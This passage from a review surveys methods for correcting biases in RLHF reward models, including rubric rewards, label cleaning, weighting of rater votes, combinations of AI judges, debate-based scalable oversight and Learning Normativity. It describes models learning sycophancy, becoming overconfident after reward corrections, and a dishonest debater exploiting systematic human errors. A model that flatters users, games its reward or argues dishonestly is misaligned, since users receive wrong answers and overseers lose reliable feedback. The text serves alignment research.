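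The method failed on sycophancy. The researchers took questions that reward models ranked correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer higher about 24–63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, but a single direction apparently represents agreement in both cases.

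### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

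Suppose, for example, that 40% of a model's answers are short and confident, 40% are long and hedged, 10% are short and hedged, and 10% are long and confident. If a length penalty multiplies the odds of a short answer by nine, the share of short answers will rise from 50% to 90%. The share that sound confident will also rise, from 50% to 74%, even though confidence is not part of the reward.

A developer who tested the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers could easily miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can produce the same results on such a set whether it works, moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. Knowing the true quality of every answer would not help. The difference appears in the new answers that a policy writes after training on the corrected reward.

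A review of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training found none that reported the evidence needed to show it had removed a bias without creating another. The review recommends testing each correction on at least two starting policies, with best-of-N sampling or further training, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These tests would have caught the overconfident trivia answers, but they cover only the biases that somebody decides to track.

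### Building the reward from a written list

Developers can also build a reward from named behaviours, so that they can see what it favours. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how its Claude models should behave. With the help of Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum

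$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the answer's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight. To set the weights, they had a model rank answers according to the constitution and found the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for three models.

Sycophancy is hard to score from a single answer, because praise for a user's poem may reflect the model's own assessment. The judge therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the praise disappears, the original answer was probably sycophantic.

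For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The rankings had favoured sycophantic answers, and a reward model trained on them in the usual way could have learned to favour such answers without anyone noticing. In the rubric, this preference appeared as a single weight that the researchers could change. The sycophancy weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

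They made the weight increasingly negative, used the new reward to select answers, and trained each model on them. They then asked the models to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after a user said they liked or disliked it. A larger penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for written arguments, which the training had left out. Some of the gap remained, partly because the AI judge sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score.

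Sign constraints can prevent such a weight by keeping the weight on any desirable behaviour at or above zero and the weight on any undesirable one at or below zero. If the rankings favour sycophancy, its weight will then usually be zero, so the reward no longer encourages sycophancy but doesn't punish it either. Someone also has to decide in advance which behaviours are desirable, and Gaebler and colleagues left the two criteria about political arguments unconstrained.

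A rubric can even block a bias that it doesn't describe. In another experiment, models recommended to each person either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the models trained with them. Those models also began to recommend films by gender, although the changed labels were all about jobs. With rubric-based rewards, the recommendations changed little, even without sign constraints.

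This worked because the rubric had a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefited, so no weight could directly express a preference for stereotypes. Similarly, Li and Cai's student that could not recognise irony was protected from its teacher's errors about it. The protection would be weaker against a preference for padded answers, because a rubric needs some criterion for thoroughness, and padded answers might score well on it.

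The method relies on the AI judge as well as the list. In these experiments, the model being trained also ranked the answers and scored them on the rubric, so its own biases could enter twice. The researchers selected from fixed sets of answers and trained models to imitate the best ones. They have not tested reinforcement learning, which would give a model more opportunity to find behaviours that the rubric leaves out.

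### Letting other models clean the labels

Another approach is to correct the labels before training. In 2024, Yeh and colleagues used their committee of eight reward models to do this for Anthropic-HH. They reversed the 7% of labels that all eight models rejected, because many of these were plain mistakes. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, they deleted pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers were often bad. They kept the other labels to preserve genuine differences of taste.

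They then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first copy's answer at least as good on 77 of 100 prompts. The first copy also predicted preferences more accurately (83% compared with 72%). However, each copy was tested on its own version of the dataset, and cleaning tends to remove the labels that are hardest to predict.

*Clean First, Align Later* compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The best method used a committee of six reward models and deleted every pair whose label most of them rejected. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained models' answers.

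| Dataset | No cleaning | Rejected pairs deleted | Rejected labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing labels is riskier than deleting them. Suppose that, on some kind of question, the committee rejects $w$ wrong labels and $c$ correct ones. Deleting them all changes the number of correct labels minus the number of wrong ones by $w - c$, and reversing them changes it by $2(w - c)$. Reversal helps twice as much as deletion if most of the rejected labels are wrong, and does twice the damage if most are correct.

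This arithmetic doesn't explain the results for PKU-SafeRLHF, where deleting pairs raised the score and reversing the same labels halved it. Deleting only the pairs that all six models rejected also roughly halved the score, to 3.27. GPT-4o, however, judged the model trained on reversed labels at least as good as the uncleaned one in 55% of comparisons, so some of the large changes in score may come from the reward model that did the scoring.

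Developers who clean data this way have to trust the committee's judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models often disagree with people about jargon and vagueness, so a committee of them could reject a rater's sound judgement and keep a poor one. The tests might not reveal this, because they used another reward model and GPT-4o to measure whether cleaning had helped. If those two share the committee's biases, adding those biases to the data will look like an improvement.

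### Giving suspect votes less weight

Developers can keep every judgement but give less weight to those that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

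Their method adds a rationality parameter $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry model (it is separate from the optimisation pressure that had the same symbol earlier):

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

When $\beta$ is high, a rater's choices follow the rewards closely. When it is near zero, they are close to coin tosses and teach the reward model very little. Developers normally use the same $\beta$ for every vote. Horter and colleagues instead had an AI judge estimate the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflected a cognitive bias, and set

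$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which a vote's $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a vote with $D = 0.2$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and a vote with $D = 0.8$ gets 0.05. A rater who avoids the mistake about Linda therefore counts almost fully, while one who makes it hardly counts at all.

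This can overturn a majority. Suppose three raters choose the wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. When the two answers have equal rewards, the slope of the total loss with respect to the right answer's lead is

$$\frac{3\beta_{\text{wrong}} - \beta_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

Training raises the right answer above the wrong one only if this is negative, which requires $\beta_{\text{right}}$ to be more than three times $\beta_{\text{wrong}}$. With the values above, $\beta_{\text{right}}$ is about 20 times $\beta_{\text{wrong}}$.

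The main experiment used a dataset of questions about 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a reference answer and a tempting wrong one. Horter and colleagues simulated the raters' votes, trained a reward model based on Mistral 7B, and used it to train a policy. The table shows how often the policy gave the reference answer. Before training, it gave that answer 42.4% of the time.

| Wrong votes for each right one | Same $\beta$ for every vote | $\beta$ adjusted by the AI judge |
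|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The middle column shows results when the majority label is wrong, a case the earlier experiments on label noise left out. In the middle row, a quarter of the votes were right, yet the ordinary policy almost never gave the right answer. This is strong evidence that training can turn a majority's mistake into one the policy makes almost every time.

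The adjusted votes helped only where the AI judge could recognise the bias. On the 21 biases where it picked out the more biased answer over 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point.

The judge also relied on trusted labels. For each bias, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge tended to rank the two answers in the wrong order, and reversed its scores if it did. Without this check, a judge that shared the raters' bias would give the biased votes full weight and discount the rest. They also used labelled data to choose $k$ and $\theta$.

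Correcting bias is harder when a question has no correct answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's explicit choices with an AI model risks paternalism, but defend their method because it applies only to biases that psychologists have documented for decades. A rater who prefers the long answer about necklaces could reasonably object to losing a vote because a model classifies that preference as irrational.

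### Combining judges that err differently

If no single judge is trustworthy, several might correct one another. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using AI judges' scores as the reward, and then tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers.

Training with one judge gave scores between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Averaging the ratings of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, gave 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each alone. That score rose to 0.347 when the policy learned nothing from the roughly 5% of answers on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale.

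The best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini when the researchers also gave more weight to the more confident judge. They measured confidence as $1/(1+\text{variance})$, using the probabilities that a judge gave to each possible rating, so a judge that split its probability between 2 and 5 counted for less than one that put nearly all of it on 4. On difficult science questions, the improvement over the best single judge, from 0.406 to 0.412, was not statistically significant.

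The method is also sensitive to the threshold for dropping disagreements. On a smaller set of medical questions, the plain average scored 0.314. Dropping disagreements above 30% raised the score to 0.330, but a threshold of 25% lowered it to 0.301 and one of 35% lowered it to 0.273. A developer would need a reliable test to find the right threshold, and part of the gain at 30% may be luck.

Filtering by disagreement can't remove a bias that the judges share. A preference for long answers is likely one such bias. The untrained model reached a limit of 4,000 characters in about 4% of its answers. After training with any one of four judges, it reached the limit in 16–97%. If all the judges reward padding, they will agree about a padded answer, and the filter will keep it.

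The filter may also discard the best evidence of a shared mistake. If one judge flags a dangerous drug interaction and the other misses it, their ratings will differ sharply, so the filter will drop that answer and the policy will learn nothing from it. Liu and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend auditing the trained models separately for shared biases.

### Letting a debater overrule the human

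The corrections so far try to identify biased judgements or behaviours. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes one that assumes only that people's mistakes are limited in number, and doesn't require anyone to find them. It concerns *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person helps to decide who wins. The debaters break a difficult claim into smaller ones until they reach questions that a person can answer. A dishonest debater could win by steering the argument towards questions that people usually get wrong.

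Irving, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$. One debater, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob chooses a rule $R$ that marks some questions, with $R(x) = 1$ if question $x$ is marked. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any other. The only limit is that the marked questions must be rare:

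$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(R(x) = 1\big) \le \varepsilon$$

With ideal debaters, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives whichever questions Bob marks. If people's mistakes fit within $\varepsilon$, Bob could have marked all of them, so a winning argument also survives those mistakes.

The earlier drug example shows the drawback of this protection. Raters were wrong on 550 of 10,000 comparisons, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 5.5%. Bob could then mark all 550 wrong verdicts and stop Alice from using them. But he could instead mark all 450 correct verdicts about drugs, and Alice could not defend a true warning that depended on them. A claim about an average is safer. If raters approved 90% of a model's answers to questions drawn from $\mu$, Bob could lower that figure by at most 5.5 points.

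In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked which kinds of argument would survive and offered a discouraging analogy. The analogy replaces the human with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant to that program, so Bob can overrule every relevant answer. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

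Wei Dai also asked how anyone could know $\varepsilon$, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by giving a team of experts more time, and compare these with people's usual answers. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option sets $\varepsilon$ by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

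Neither option fully answers the objection. A comparison with experts reveals only mistakes the experts avoid, so it would miss any bias they share with everyone else. A value of $\varepsilon$ chosen to keep debates productive could be far below the real error rate. Irving's reply also doesn't address the oracle analogy, which seems the more serious problem because many important claims depend on a few specific facts.

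The choice of $\mu$ raises another difficulty, which Irving points out in the proposal. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions that people normally face, trained debaters might ask mostly strange questions that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. People could be wrong about nearly all of these without violating the assumption. Developers could instead base $\mu$ on the questions that the debates reach, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people are reliable on questions nobody normally asks.

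Bob's rule would also be far too large to write down, since it covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Developers could test Cliff on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to work out a strategy for the whole debate in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

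Researchers have studied the rule only in theory. More recently, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, warned that debate may not work for difficult research questions because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

### Doubting every kind of feedback

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* treats every source of feedback as fallible. Demski's main example is language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules, yet most children learn to recognise mistakes, including their teachers'. Demski wants an AI system to learn right and wrong behaviour in a similar way.

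Suppose raters reward long answers, and a developer tells the system to ignore length. The system then becomes so brief that it leaves out safety warnings, and someone points out that it has taken the instruction too literally. That comment is feedback about how to interpret feedback, and it could be mistaken too. Correcting it would take feedback at a higher level, and so on without end. Demski proposes a single system that learns at all these levels at once, so that a lesson about one kind of feedback can change how it interprets the others. People could comment on how the system reasons as well as on its answers.

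In a review approved by Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objects that even a system that judges its own way of learning depends heavily on its initial assumptions. Two such systems might never agree on which feedback to believe. For example, one system might start out 90% sure that the votes for long answers are mistaken, and another 90% sure that the instruction to ignore length is mistaken. If all later feedback fits both views equally well, each system will remain 90% sure. As with shared bias, the feedback lacks the information needed to tell which view is right, so that information would have to come from the system's initial assumptions.

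Demski's own attempted solution has a similar weakness. It uses *quantilizers*, systems that choose at random from the better options in a set considered safe, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Other quantilizers choose the scoring rule and the safe set, and the process repeats until another round changes nothing. Demski acknowledges that harmful components at the start could select harmless-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, leaving later feedback nothing to correct. The review also disputes the comparison with language, because no single ideal of good English covers both a novelist and a journalist.

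The reviewers still consider the agenda useful as a description of open problems, which is its only stated aim. It explains why adding another layer of checking never removes the need to trust something, but it offers no working method for removing a bias.

### What each correction assumes

| Correction | What developers have to trust | Bias it can remove | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction from a reward model | The examples that define the bias | Length bias and dislike of hedging | Sycophancy, and any bias that nobody lists |
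| Rubric-based reward | The criteria, the direction of each one and the AI judge | Visible incentives such as sycophancy, and some biases that the criteria can't express | The AI judge's own biases, and any that a listed criterion lets in |
| Cleaning labels with a committee of reward models | The committee's taste | Careless mistakes and biases that the committee doesn't share | Biases shared with the committee, which may also add its own |
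| Giving suspect votes less weight | An AI judge, and labelled examples of each bias | Biases that the judge recognises, even if most raters have them | Biases that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Combining several AI judges | That the judges make different mistakes | Mistakes peculiar to one judge | Biases that all the judges share |
| Letting a debater overrule the human | That people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions | In theory, any mistakes that fit within $\varepsilon$ | Mistakes beyond $\varepsilon$ |
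| Learning from feedback at every level | The system's initial assumptions | None demonstrated so far | Any bias that the initial assumptions protect |
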